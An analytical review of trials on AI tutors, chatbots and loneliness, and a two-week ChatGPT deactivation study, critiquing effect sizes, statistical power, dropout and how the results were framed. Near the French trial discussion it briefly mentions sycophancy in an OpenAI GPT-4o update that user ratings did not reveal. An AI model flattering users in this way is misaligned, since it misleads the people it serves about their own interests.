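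Assigning whole schools would reduce statistical power even further, but it would better separate the treatment and control groups. In Sierra Leone, teachers of control classes said they planned topics with colleagues who used Gemini and gave extra lessons so that their own pupils would keep up. In Tennessee, each grade kept its assignment as pupils moved up, so a quarter of the control pupils in the second year had been in the programme the year before. Both problems would tend to make the tutors look less effective than they were.

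### From standard deviations to "years of learning"

Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, announced the result for Google DeepMind as "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress" in eight weeks. The conversion rests on work by Evans and Yuan (2019), in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*. They used reading tests that adults had taken in five low- and middle-income countries, and found that each extra year of schooling went with a score 0.15 to 0.21 SD higher. Dividing the trial's result by these figures gives the range:

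0.258 ÷ 0.21 = 1.2 years

0.258 ÷ 0.15 = 1.7 years

The arithmetic is right, but the benchmark suits this trial poorly. It describes how well adults read, often long after leaving school, whereas the pupils took a mathematics test on which half the questions covered that term's curriculum. The researchers who ran the Taipei programming trial used a different benchmark, assuming that pupils gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, which would change the same result to 0.9 to 1.3 years.

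Google's technical report cites a different paper for the conversion, *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (2022), in which Evans and Yuan warn that standard deviations aren't always comparable between tests. The paper also collects the effects found in other trials in low- and middle-income countries, which are a better basis for judging the result. The median effect on mathematics scores was 0.07 SD, and only about one in ten exceeded 0.31 SD, so 0.258 SD is large by comparison. Smaller trials tend to report larger effects, though, so a national programme might well achieve less.

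Ghahramani adds that pupils who met the target of 12 hours with Gemini gained even more, 1.8 to 2.5 years. The researchers in effect divided the overall gain by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours, which assumes that a pupil with 11 hours gained nothing. They also write that pupils gained 0.016 SD more for each extra hour of Guided Learning, but this is the overall gain spread evenly over the hours. They would have to assign different amounts of use to different classes to find out whether 20 hours are better than 10.

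### Human tutors who check the AI's messages

In an earlier trial, Google put a human tutor between the AI and the pupil. The trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025), involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The pupils used Eedi, an online mathematics platform, and the AI was LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching.

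The researchers first randomly assigned each pupil to either written hints or live tutoring by text chat. Each time a pupil in the tutoring arm got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform randomly assigned them either a human tutor working alone or a human tutor supervising LearnLM. Supervising tutors could send, edit or replace LearnLM's drafts. They sent 76% of the drafts with no more than a character or two changed, and a review of all 3,617 drafts found five factual errors.

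Both kinds of tutoring were much better than hints at helping pupils correct the question they had just missed. About 93% succeeded with supervised LearnLM, 91% with a human tutor and 65% with a hint. The first question of the next unit was a harder test, because it covered a new topic and pupils had no help. They answered it correctly 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM session, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain (interval −1.4 to 12.4), but its lead over hints is clear.

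Because a qualified teacher approved every message, this trial can't show that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", as Stanford's SCALE Initiative concludes in *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*. The teachers' most common reason for editing messages was to change the pace, often because pupils were getting fed up with LearnLM's questions. One teacher recalled pupils who had the right answer and just wanted to leave. Without the teacher, some of them might have stopped replying, as pupils in Tennessee often did.

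The same pupil could have LearnLM on Monday and a human tutor on Wednesday. This made the comparison efficient, because each pupil served partly as their own control, but the researchers couldn't measure the effect of a term with LearnLM. They acknowledge this and recommend longer trials that keep each pupil with one kind of tutor and use outside tests.

SCALE also describes a spring 2024 trial with 1,000 elementary school pupils of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies that human tutors can give their pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to nine points more likely if their tutor was less experienced or lower-rated. Here the AI may have helped mainly by improving the human's teaching, since tutors with the tool were more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking.

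### Study mode against Google and YouTube

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students through material and checks their understanding. The trial included more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The other two groups used slightly different versions of study mode in sessions of nominally 40 minutes. OpenAI does not name the model used.

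In microeconomics, students who were offered study mode scored about 15% higher. This is a relative difference, like 69 points instead of 60, so it can't be compared with effects reported in standard deviations without knowing how widely scores varied. In neuroscience, OpenAI found no clear difference between the groups. It reports that sign-up and technical problems reduced the time students spent with study mode. That may explain the result, but study mode may also suit some subjects better than others. OpenAI published these figures while it was still analysing the data, so they deserve less weight than the results from Tennessee or Sierra Leone.

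### Why the results differ

The trials differed in more than the tutor, so gains of 0.258 SD in Sierra Leone and 0.06 SD in Tennessee don't show that Gemini is four times as good a tutor as Khanmigo. Pupils in the Guided Learning classes averaged about 15 hours with Gemini in a single term, while pupils in Tennessee spent about 11 hours on Khan Academy in the whole second year, and little of that with Khanmigo. Time doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because the gain per hour was also about twice as large in Sierra Leone.

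The comparators differed even more, which matters because a tutor can more easily improve on lessons from which pupils are learning little. Khanmigo was compared with small-group teaching and rival software. Guided Learning was compared with ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers, where the control pupils' scores rose by only 0.007 SD over the term, though the margin of error is wide.

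Adults also played a larger part in Sierra Leone. Teachers wrote the opening prompts, told pupils when to start and helped pairs who were stuck, while a monitor at each school charged the tablets and dealt with technical faults. On Eedi, a tutor opened the chat as soon as a pupil made a mistake. In Tennessee, a teacher ran the session, but pupils usually had to start the conversation. These differences plausibly mattered a great deal. Chalkbeat quotes Oreopoulos and Low's suggestion that "human attention is the key ingredient". However, none of these trials randomly varied the amount of adult help. In the literacy study that did, the extra help did not raise achievement.

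Differences between the tests probably explain some of the gap too. The Tennessee trial used a standard national test that schools already gave every term. The Sierra Leone test was multiple choice, and half its questions came from the term's curriculum. Evans and Yuan found that effects on multiple-choice tests tend to be about twice as large as on tests with open-ended questions. The Eedi trial used pupils' answers to the next question in the same product, which is even closer to what they had just practised.

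Google and OpenAI tested their own products, while Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the Tennessee trial. Google preregistered its analysis and hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, which wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. These steps make biased scores unlikely, but Google still announced the result in years of learning and left out grade 7.

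### When use is a fair measure

Pupils in Turkey used plain GPT-4 freely and did worse on the exam, while pupils in Tennessee may have gained little from Khanmigo because they hardly used it. Heavy use of a mathematics chatbot can therefore be a good or a bad sign, and a developer needs other evidence to tell which.

Use is a fair intermediate measure when trials have already shown that a particular kind of use improves unaided performance and the metric counts that kind of use. For Khanmigo, the share of mistakes after which a pupil asks a mathematical question would be a better candidate than the number of chats, since a chat may not be about maths. Usage data also help interpret a trial that finds no effect. Children in the literacy study used the tutor for only two to five minutes a week, so the result doesn't show that the tutor would fail if they used it more.

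Usage is a poor measure of a tutor's success when someone other than the pupil decides it. Ghahramani contrasts the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours in Sierra Leone with the 5% typical of voluntary educational technology, and takes this as a sign that they enjoyed class more. Teachers did describe children rushing to lessons, but the researchers counted hours mainly from attendance at timetabled lessons. Khanmigo also did well by that measure, since pupils in Tennessee attended 94% of their sessions. Khan Academy will face a similar problem with its redesign. If Khanmigo starts the conversations, their number will probably rise whether or not pupils learn more.

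A developer can find out whether extra use helps by randomly assigning it and then testing pupils without the tutor. Oreopoulos, Low and two colleagues tried this with another AI tutor in a single class in the same Tennessee district. They randomized access to the tutor and whether pupils had to use it after a mistake. The tutor's help made pupils more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the gains were small and too imprecise to show whether the benefit had lasted.

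## Daily chatbot conversation and loneliness: two trials

Some companies sell chatbots as friends, and many people talk to general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT about their private lives. Measuring whether this makes them less lonely is harder than testing whether a tutor has taught them algebra, because researchers have to ask people how they feel, and the answers depend on how and when they ask.

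Most studies of loneliness use some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, developed at the University of California, Los Angeles. The full version has 20 statements, such as "I am no longer close to anyone". People rate each from 0 (never feel this way) to 3 (often feel this way), for a total between 0 and 60. Shorter versions have three or eight items. The questions normally cover how someone feels in general, but researchers can also ask how lonely they feel right now, which can change within minutes.

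### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial with nine arms of about 109 people each. Everyone used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral chatbot voice or a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which appears to draw on the same trial, adds that the researchers asked people to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, sent daily reminders, and gave a daily prompt to those assigned personal or impersonal topics.

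The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire. They measured loneliness with the eight-item UCLA scale. They measured contact with other people with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, which includes questions such as how many friends someone sees or hears from at least once a month. They used the Affective Dependence Scale for emotional dependence on the chatbot and the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale for use that resembles an addiction.

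Neither the voice nor the topic made a significant difference to any of the four outcomes, but small effects are still possible. About 327 people used each mode, so by the usual formula a comparison of two modes had 80% power only for effects of about 0.22 SD or more. The true threshold is probably somewhat lower, because adjusting for people's starting scores can increase precision.

People who used the chatbot more fared consistently worse, whichever arm they were in, but they chose how much to use it, so this is only a correlation.

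The trial also had no arm without a chatbot, so it can show whether one way of using ChatGPT is better than another, but not whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier.

### One trial, two abstracts

Fang and colleagues released their results in March 2025 and revised them in October. Both abstracts describe the same 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, but give quite different impressions of the results.

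In March, the researchers wrote that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users, and that personal topics slightly increased loneliness. Only then did they report that heavy use correlated with worse outcomes. In the October abstract, they instead began the results with "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions", and then reported that people who "voluntarily" used the chatbot more did worse.

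The second version is the better guide. Comparing heavy voice users with heavy text users is no longer a randomized comparison, because people decided how much to use the chatbot after the researchers had assigned them to an arm. The trial also had many chances to produce a false positive. Comparing each type of voice with text, and each assigned type of topic with free choice, gives four comparisons for each of four outcomes, or 16 in all. If no treatment had any effect and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

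Readers of the March version focused mostly on the correlation between heavy use and loneliness, and some made it sound like an effect. Clark (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, told designers that heavy use "travels with loneliness, emotional dependence, and other negative social impacts". "Travels with" accurately describes a correlation, but "impacts" implies that heavy use was the cause. TrendWatching, which reports on consumer trends, wrote that intensive users "reported increased loneliness". *Supportive?*, a press feature reposted by the MIT Media Lab, stated more carefully that heavy use "did correlate" with loneliness. Readers paid much less attention to the finding that random assignment had made little difference, perhaps because the first abstract hardly suggested it.

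Surveys outside the trial also find that heavy users are lonelier. CRÉDOC, a French research centre, found that 40% of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes always or often feel alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. Such use was also more common among people with several complaints such as insomnia and depression (17%) than among people with none (6%). Here too, unhappiness may lead people to use chatbots.

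In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. People who kept using the characters intensively, as companions, or as confidants had lower well-being and spent less time with people in person about 12 months later. The researchers suggest that time with the chatbot displaces time with people. That is plausible, but they measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. They also reached only 439 of the original 1,182 users at follow-up. The estimated links between chatbot use and well-being through time with people were small, at about 0.02 SD of well-being for each SD of chatbot use.

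### A stranger, a chatbot or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia included groups that didn't use a chatbot. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends and not yet made new ones. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student. Others texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence about their day.

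Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, according to 404 Media. OpenAI released that model in July 2024 and Li submitted her thesis on the trial in August 2025, so the students probably took part in autumn 2024. The researchers told Sam to listen actively, validate students' feelings and show that it cared. Students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day with either kind of partner.

The students completed the UCLA scale before the trial and again on day 15. Only those who had texted another student reported lower loneliness than before. They also ended up less lonely than the diary group, while the chatbot group did no better than the diary group. 404 Media reports that loneliness fell by around 2% in both the Sam and diary groups. The newspaper Ara wrote that all three groups became somewhat less lonely, which fits these small declines.

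Two percent is close to nothing, but the trial was too small to show that Sam had no effect. With about 99 students per arm, it had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.40 SD between two arms, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for loneliness at the start. Sam might have been slightly better or worse than a diary without the researchers noticing. In her thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) describes the chatbot's benefits as "smaller" than a peer's, which is more cautious than UBC's headline and fits the size of the trial better.

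*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages, so coldness doesn't explain why Sam did worse. But the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as get it. This explanation is reasonable but remains a guess, because the researchers didn't randomize how much support students gave.

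Another, simpler explanation is that students in the peer group were texting a possible new friend on the same campus. They met their partner briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and by the end a third of them had exchanged contact details. A fellow student can also come to lunch or help them find their way around campus. Comparing a chatbot with such a partner is right for a university that could pair up its new students, but it is less informative about people who have nobody to text.

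### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026). In one experiment in April 2023, people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, another person, YouTube or their own thoughts. Others talked to a chatbot that posed as a person, and the researchers kept only those who believed it. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3. People answered three UCLA loneliness questions before and after, rating how they felt at that moment from 0 to 100.

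| Fifteen minutes with | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| A chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about as much with the chatbot as with another person, and the researchers conclude that only another person reduced it as much as the chatbot did. The evidence that the chatbot worked better than YouTube is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Loneliness also fell by three points in the YouTube group, just short of statistical significance, and a significant fall in one group and a nearly significant fall in another don't show that the two falls differ. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited for failing a comprehension question, but the results were similar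 when they included them.

A second experiment, in April 2024, lasted a week and used GPT-4 with a memory of earlier conversations. One group talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day and reported their loneliness before and after each conversation. The control group only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before the conversations and 30.7 after them, a fall of 0.20 SD. Right after talking to the chatbot, people were about five points less lonely than the control group.

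The scores give no sign that the relief lasted until the next day, though the comparison is rough. The chatbot group's loneliness scores just before each day's conversation averaged 36.6, while the control group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness fell during the week in the chatbot group, but it fell at least as fast in the control group, where it dropped by about 1.4 points a day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have made people feel cared for.

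That drift is a reason for caution about studies with no comparison group. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and loneliness declined. The chatbot may well have helped them, but in the week-long experiment loneliness also declined among people who had no chatbot.

De Freitas and colleagues also found that people who sent the chatbot more messages had a slightly larger fall in loneliness. Fang and colleagues found that heavier users fared worse. Neither team randomized the amount of use, and the correlations have opposite signs, so there is good reason not to treat either as an effect of heavier use.

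In May 2024, De Freitas and colleagues ran the experiment that best isolates the effect of the chatbot's manner. They randomly assigned 1,381 people to a caring companion, a formal assistant or a bot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, all using GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and it barely changed with the limited bot. The companion's advantage over the assistant was 0.38 SD, and people felt much more "heard" by it. Some of this may be politeness, because many people who are asked how lonely they are before and after using a caring chatbot can guess what answer is expected. In a further experiment, the researchers asked only afterwards and still found the benefit, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

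These results conflict less with the Vancouver trial than the headlines suggest. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt moments after a conversation and found relief. Li and colleagues also found a short-term benefit, as students' daily reports were less negative after texting Sam than after writing in the diary. But when they asked about loneliness on day 15, the chatbot had reduced it very little, if at all. A conversation with a chatbot seems to offer temporary relief, which can be well worth having even if it doesn't change how many friends a person has.

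### Word games and ordinary life

Longer trials have mostly had similar results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Word games are a good comparison because they take the same time and also involve typing alone in a similar app, so any difference should come from the companionship.

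The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness on the 20-item UCLA scale or in satisfaction with their social lives. Like the Vancouver trial, this one could easily have missed a modest effect, since only 155 people finished it, enough for 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.45 SD. After one and two weeks, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, but that difference had disappeared by the third week. The early difference might mean that Replika left people wanting more human contact, but it might also be chance.

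People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score higher on the separate questionnaire about their social health. As with the Turkish pupils' ratings of their own learning, people's sense that a chatbot helped them may be a poor guide to whether it did. Guingrich and Graziano also contacted people four weeks after the trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games had by then proved more habit-forming than Replika, so the trial doesn't support the idea that companions become a habit for everyone who tries them.

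In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) compared daily chatbot conversations with life as usual, which Fang and colleagues could not do. Fréget's team asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as before, which for some will have included using AI. Osmonbekov reports that 12,365 adults took part.

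The people who had the conversations became lonelier than the control group. They were also less satisfied with their lives, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone, but they rated the conversations as pleasant. Ratings alone would not have revealed the harm, much as they did not reveal the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan for the trial, set out rival predictions. Talking to an AI might help people make sense of their worries or encourage them to ruminate, and it might give them the confidence to see friends or take the friends' place. The results fit the more negative prediction in both cases. The increase in dinners eaten alone is especially informative because mood is less likely to affect a count of dinners than a rating of loneliness, although people still had to remember and report the dinners.

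The French result deserves more weight than any of the smaller trials on whether daily personal conversations help people in general. But the researchers planned for a sample that could detect effects of about 0.06 SD, so a significant rise in loneliness could still be small. People in the treatment group also knew that they were in a study of AI and well-being, and they reported their own use. The control group had no daily task, so the instruction to talk about personal matters might have mattered more than the AI. Dwelling on one's concerns every day for a month might make people feel worse even if they did it on paper. A diary arm like the one in Vancouver would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from that of the daily task. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) provides some support for the French result, since people who gave up AI for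 two weeks became less lonely.

Li and colleagues found no harm from Sam, but this doesn't contradict the French result. A trial with about 100 students per arm would probably not detect a 0.1 SD rise in loneliness, and the diary group also had a daily activity.

What people would do without the chatbot matters most for those who are very isolated, and the trials provide the least evidence about them. Most of the Vancouver students were not very lonely at the start. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on that trial, told UBC Psychology that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet others. In the 15-minute experiment, people left alone with their thoughts became about five points lonelier, while people with a chatbot became about seven points less lonely. That may be the relevant comparison for a widower who would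 otherwise spend the evening in silence. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people like him to a companion chatbot, regular phone calls from a volunteer, or neither, and asking some months later how lonely they are, before they have talked to anyone that day.

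## Two weeks without AI assistants: a trial with ChatGPT users

Most people who use ChatGPT use it to draft emails, look things up or decide what to buy, not as a friend. Because most people who want a chatbot already have one, researchers can test whether this kind of use also affects loneliness by paying randomly chosen users to stop for a while. Researchers had already used this design, called a deactivation experiment, to study social media.

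### Paying people to leave Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which randomly chosen Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarized, and they reported higher well-being. After the experiment, they continued to use Facebook much less.

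Two of the researchers later worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

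The control group was also paid to quit, but for a shorter time. If the controls had carried on as normal, they would have been in a noticeably different kind of study, and they might have answered the questions differently or dropped out more often. With both groups quitting, the arms differ only in how long the break lasts and how much participants are paid. The drawback is that the trial measures the effect of five extra weeks off, not six.

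People who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram produced a gain of 0.041 SD, which was not statistically significant after correction for the study's many other outcomes. Seven earlier, much smaller trials of quitting social media had found an average gain of 0.11 SD, so the first estimates for AI may also shrink in larger trials.

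Allcott and colleagues also checked what they would have concluded without random assignment. They compared heavier users with lighter ones and followed the same users over time. These comparisons were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes suggested harm where the experiment found benefit, or the reverse.

### What a month without AI is worth

Economists also measure how much people value a free product by finding the smallest payment they would accept to give it up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 US users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month. Each person got one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. More people accept as the offer rises, so the researchers could fit a curve to the answers and estimate how many users would accept each amount.

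Half of users would give up AI for a month in exchange for about $11. The average amount required was much higher, at $124.50, because some users value AI very highly; 12% refused even $500. Multiplying the average by 115 million US users and 12 months gives a total value of about $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users.

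These answers are hypothetical, and people might choose differently if they really had to quit. Even an accurate price can be a poor guide to well-being, because people can only price the effects they notice. In the 2018 trial, Allcott and colleagues found that people valued Facebook less after four weeks without it. Someone pricing a month without ChatGPT will probably think of the emails they would have to write themselves, but not of the colleague they might ask for help instead.

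People may also want a high price to give up a product because everyone around them uses it. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten frequent users in South Korea keep diaries while they went four working days without chatbots. One participant had come to think that "you're the only one losing out if you don't" use them.

The price users put on giving up AI also measures something different from their well-being. A freelance translator who gets through twice as much work with AI could reasonably want hundreds of dollars to give it up, even if using it makes her a little lonelier. So a high price doesn't rule out harm, and people who feel less lonely after quitting may still be worse off overall.

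### The ChatGPT trial

Dora Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran a deactivation experiment with 625 US ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They reported it that November in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. The experiment can show what happens when people stop using ChatGPT, unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which everyone used it. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month, with whichever models it offered at the time. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

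The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without them for one day. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those held on a phone. It could not detect the use of rival assistants on a phone, so the researchers relied on people to report it. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had kept to their assigned break.

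Participants filled in a survey before the two-week break, four more during it, and another survey two weeks after it ended. They also sent in eleven short daily reports on their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socializing and working.

### Less lonely, but not noticeably happier

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). A drop of that size would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

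| Outcome during the two weeks | Difference between the groups (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions, from surveys | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
| Social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time socializing, from daily reports | +0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
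| Time working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |

The abstract lists more time socializing among the significant effects. The average difference in socializing time was not significant, but the gap between the groups grew clearly over the two weeks.

The researchers found no significant change in mood or general well-being. Quitting may have changed people's social lives without making them happier, at least within two weeks. Or it may have lifted their mood by too little to detect. The gain from leaving Facebook was only 0.06 SD, and a trial of this size could easily miss an effect that small.

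People worked about as many hours without AI, but the trial didn't establish whether they did the work as well or got as much done, as The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* points out. The diaries Oh and colleagues collected suggest that some may not have. One student put tasks off until the study was over and stopped trying to write perfect English to her professor. Another gave up on organizing information, which she would normally have left to a chatbot. An English teacher took so much longer to prepare materials that she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

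Two weeks after the break, when people were free to use AI again, the two-week group was 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group. This doesn't show that the benefit grew from the 0.10 SD found during the break, because that figure averages four surveys, while the 0.16 comes from a single survey that only 442 people answered, and the margins of error overlap. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD each, although the groups had not differed significantly on either measure when the break ended.

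The two-week group reported that they continued to spend less time using AI, by 0.43 SD, which could explain a lasting effect. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was small and too uncertain to confirm the self-reports.

### Asking a person instead of ChatGPT

AI could help people finish work sooner and leave them more time for friends, or it could replace conversations they would otherwise have had. Zhao and colleagues consider the second more likely. For example, someone who wants a recipe can ask ChatGPT instead of ringing their mother, but on the phone they may also talk about other things. On this view, even purely practical use of AI can make people lonelier, because they lose many small occasions to talk to each other.

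Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of using AI. But when the researchers sorted the two-week group's written comments by theme, only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, or about 20 people if everyone who finished the final survey commented. More (18.8%) described seeking out others in general, 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions, and 8.5% felt more present in conversations. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

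The Korean diaries also fit this explanation. Participants had come to feel that they burdened people by asking them questions, and one feared being called a "finger prince", slang for someone who asks others what he could easily look up. Without chatbots they had to ask anyway, and two found people more helpful than the chatbot had been. Because the study had only ten participants and no control group, the diaries can suggest how contact might increase but can't show how often it does.

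Zhao and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate change. They first estimated how much quitting increased the time people spent socializing after one week. Then they estimated how strongly that time was associated with loneliness at the end of the break, and multiplied the two figures:

effect through socializing = (effect of quitting on socializing) × (association of socializing with later loneliness)

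The result was a reduction in loneliness of 0.025 SD (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.057). The same calculation for satisfaction with social interactions gave 0.054 SD (0.010 to 0.104). The two figures come from separate models and may overlap, so they can't be added.

Random assignment protects only the first half of this calculation from confounding. The researchers didn't randomize how much people socialized, so something else may explain why those who socialized more were less lonely later. Satisfaction with one's social life is also so close to loneliness that the analysis may partly be measuring the same feeling twice.

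The analysis also didn't measure how often people asked others for help. It modestly supports the idea that more or better contact reduced loneliness, but it can't show that people had more contact because they had lost AI's help with tasks. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and write only that changes in social interaction "may" have contributed.

If AI replaces human contact, people who use it for hours a day should gain more from quitting than people who use it for 15 minutes. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this. They did find that loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, and suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. That is possible, but early adopters of ChatGPT may differ from later ones in other ways. A more direct test would block AI only for questions that a friend or colleague could answer, and count how often people asked someone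 instead.

### Dropouts, payments and a changed analysis

The most serious weakness is attrition. About 14% of the two-week group did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. The one-day break was meant to prevent such a gap, but people with an $80 bonus at stake probably had more reason to stay than people who had already finished their one-day break.

If the controls who dropped out were busy people with plenty of friends, quitting AI would look more helpful than it was. A worst-case calculation shows roughly how much this could matter. Equalizing the completion rates would mean removing about 14% of the people who finished in the two-week group. If those were its least lonely members, and loneliness scores followed a bell curve, the group's average loneliness would rise by about 0.25 SD, more than enough to cancel the benefit. That assumption is extreme, and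 adjusting for people's initial loneliness would narrow the range of possible effects. But when Allcott and colleagues made a similar calculation for the 2020 trial, the Facebook result held up, because the completion rates there differed by only about two percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues addressed dropout in two ways. Their main analysis uses every completed survey, including surveys from people who later left. They also gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts, and got effects of similar size and direction at the end of the break. These checks make it less likely that dropout explains the result, but they can't correct for differences that the researchers didn't measure, such as whether someone had an unusually busy fortnight.

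The trial may also have overestimated the effect. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. Measuring loneliness repeatedly made the trial more precise than that plan suggests, but an estimate below about 0.09 SD would still not have been significant. As in the Sierra Leone trial, if the true effect was smaller than that, any significant estimate would have been too large.

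They also changed their preregistered analysis, which compared the first and last surveys. For the main results, they used a model that combines all the waves and adjusts for demographic differences. This model makes better use of the data. They disclosed the change and report that the results hold without the demographic adjustment. Still, a p-value of 0.028 is close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that analysis choices could affect whether the result is significant. They had preregistered loneliness and mood as separate predictions and did not correct for testing both. The simplest correction would double the p-value to 0.056, just above the threshold.

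Participants knew how long they had given up AI for, and many could probably guess what the researchers expected. Those who kept to the two-week break also received $80, compared with $5.71 for those who kept to the one-day break, and the extra $74 may itself have paid for a dinner or two with friends. If people had simply been pleased about the money or eager to give encouraging answers, their mood and general well-being would probably have improved too. Neither clearly did, which is some evidence against both explanations.

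The reports of social contact are harder to check. In the 2020 trial, Allcott and colleagues had phone records for about a quarter of participants. In those records, people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent no less time on their phones. The 2018 trial, which relied on self-reports, had suggested a larger shift to life offline. People who give up ChatGPT may likewise overestimate how much more they see their friends.

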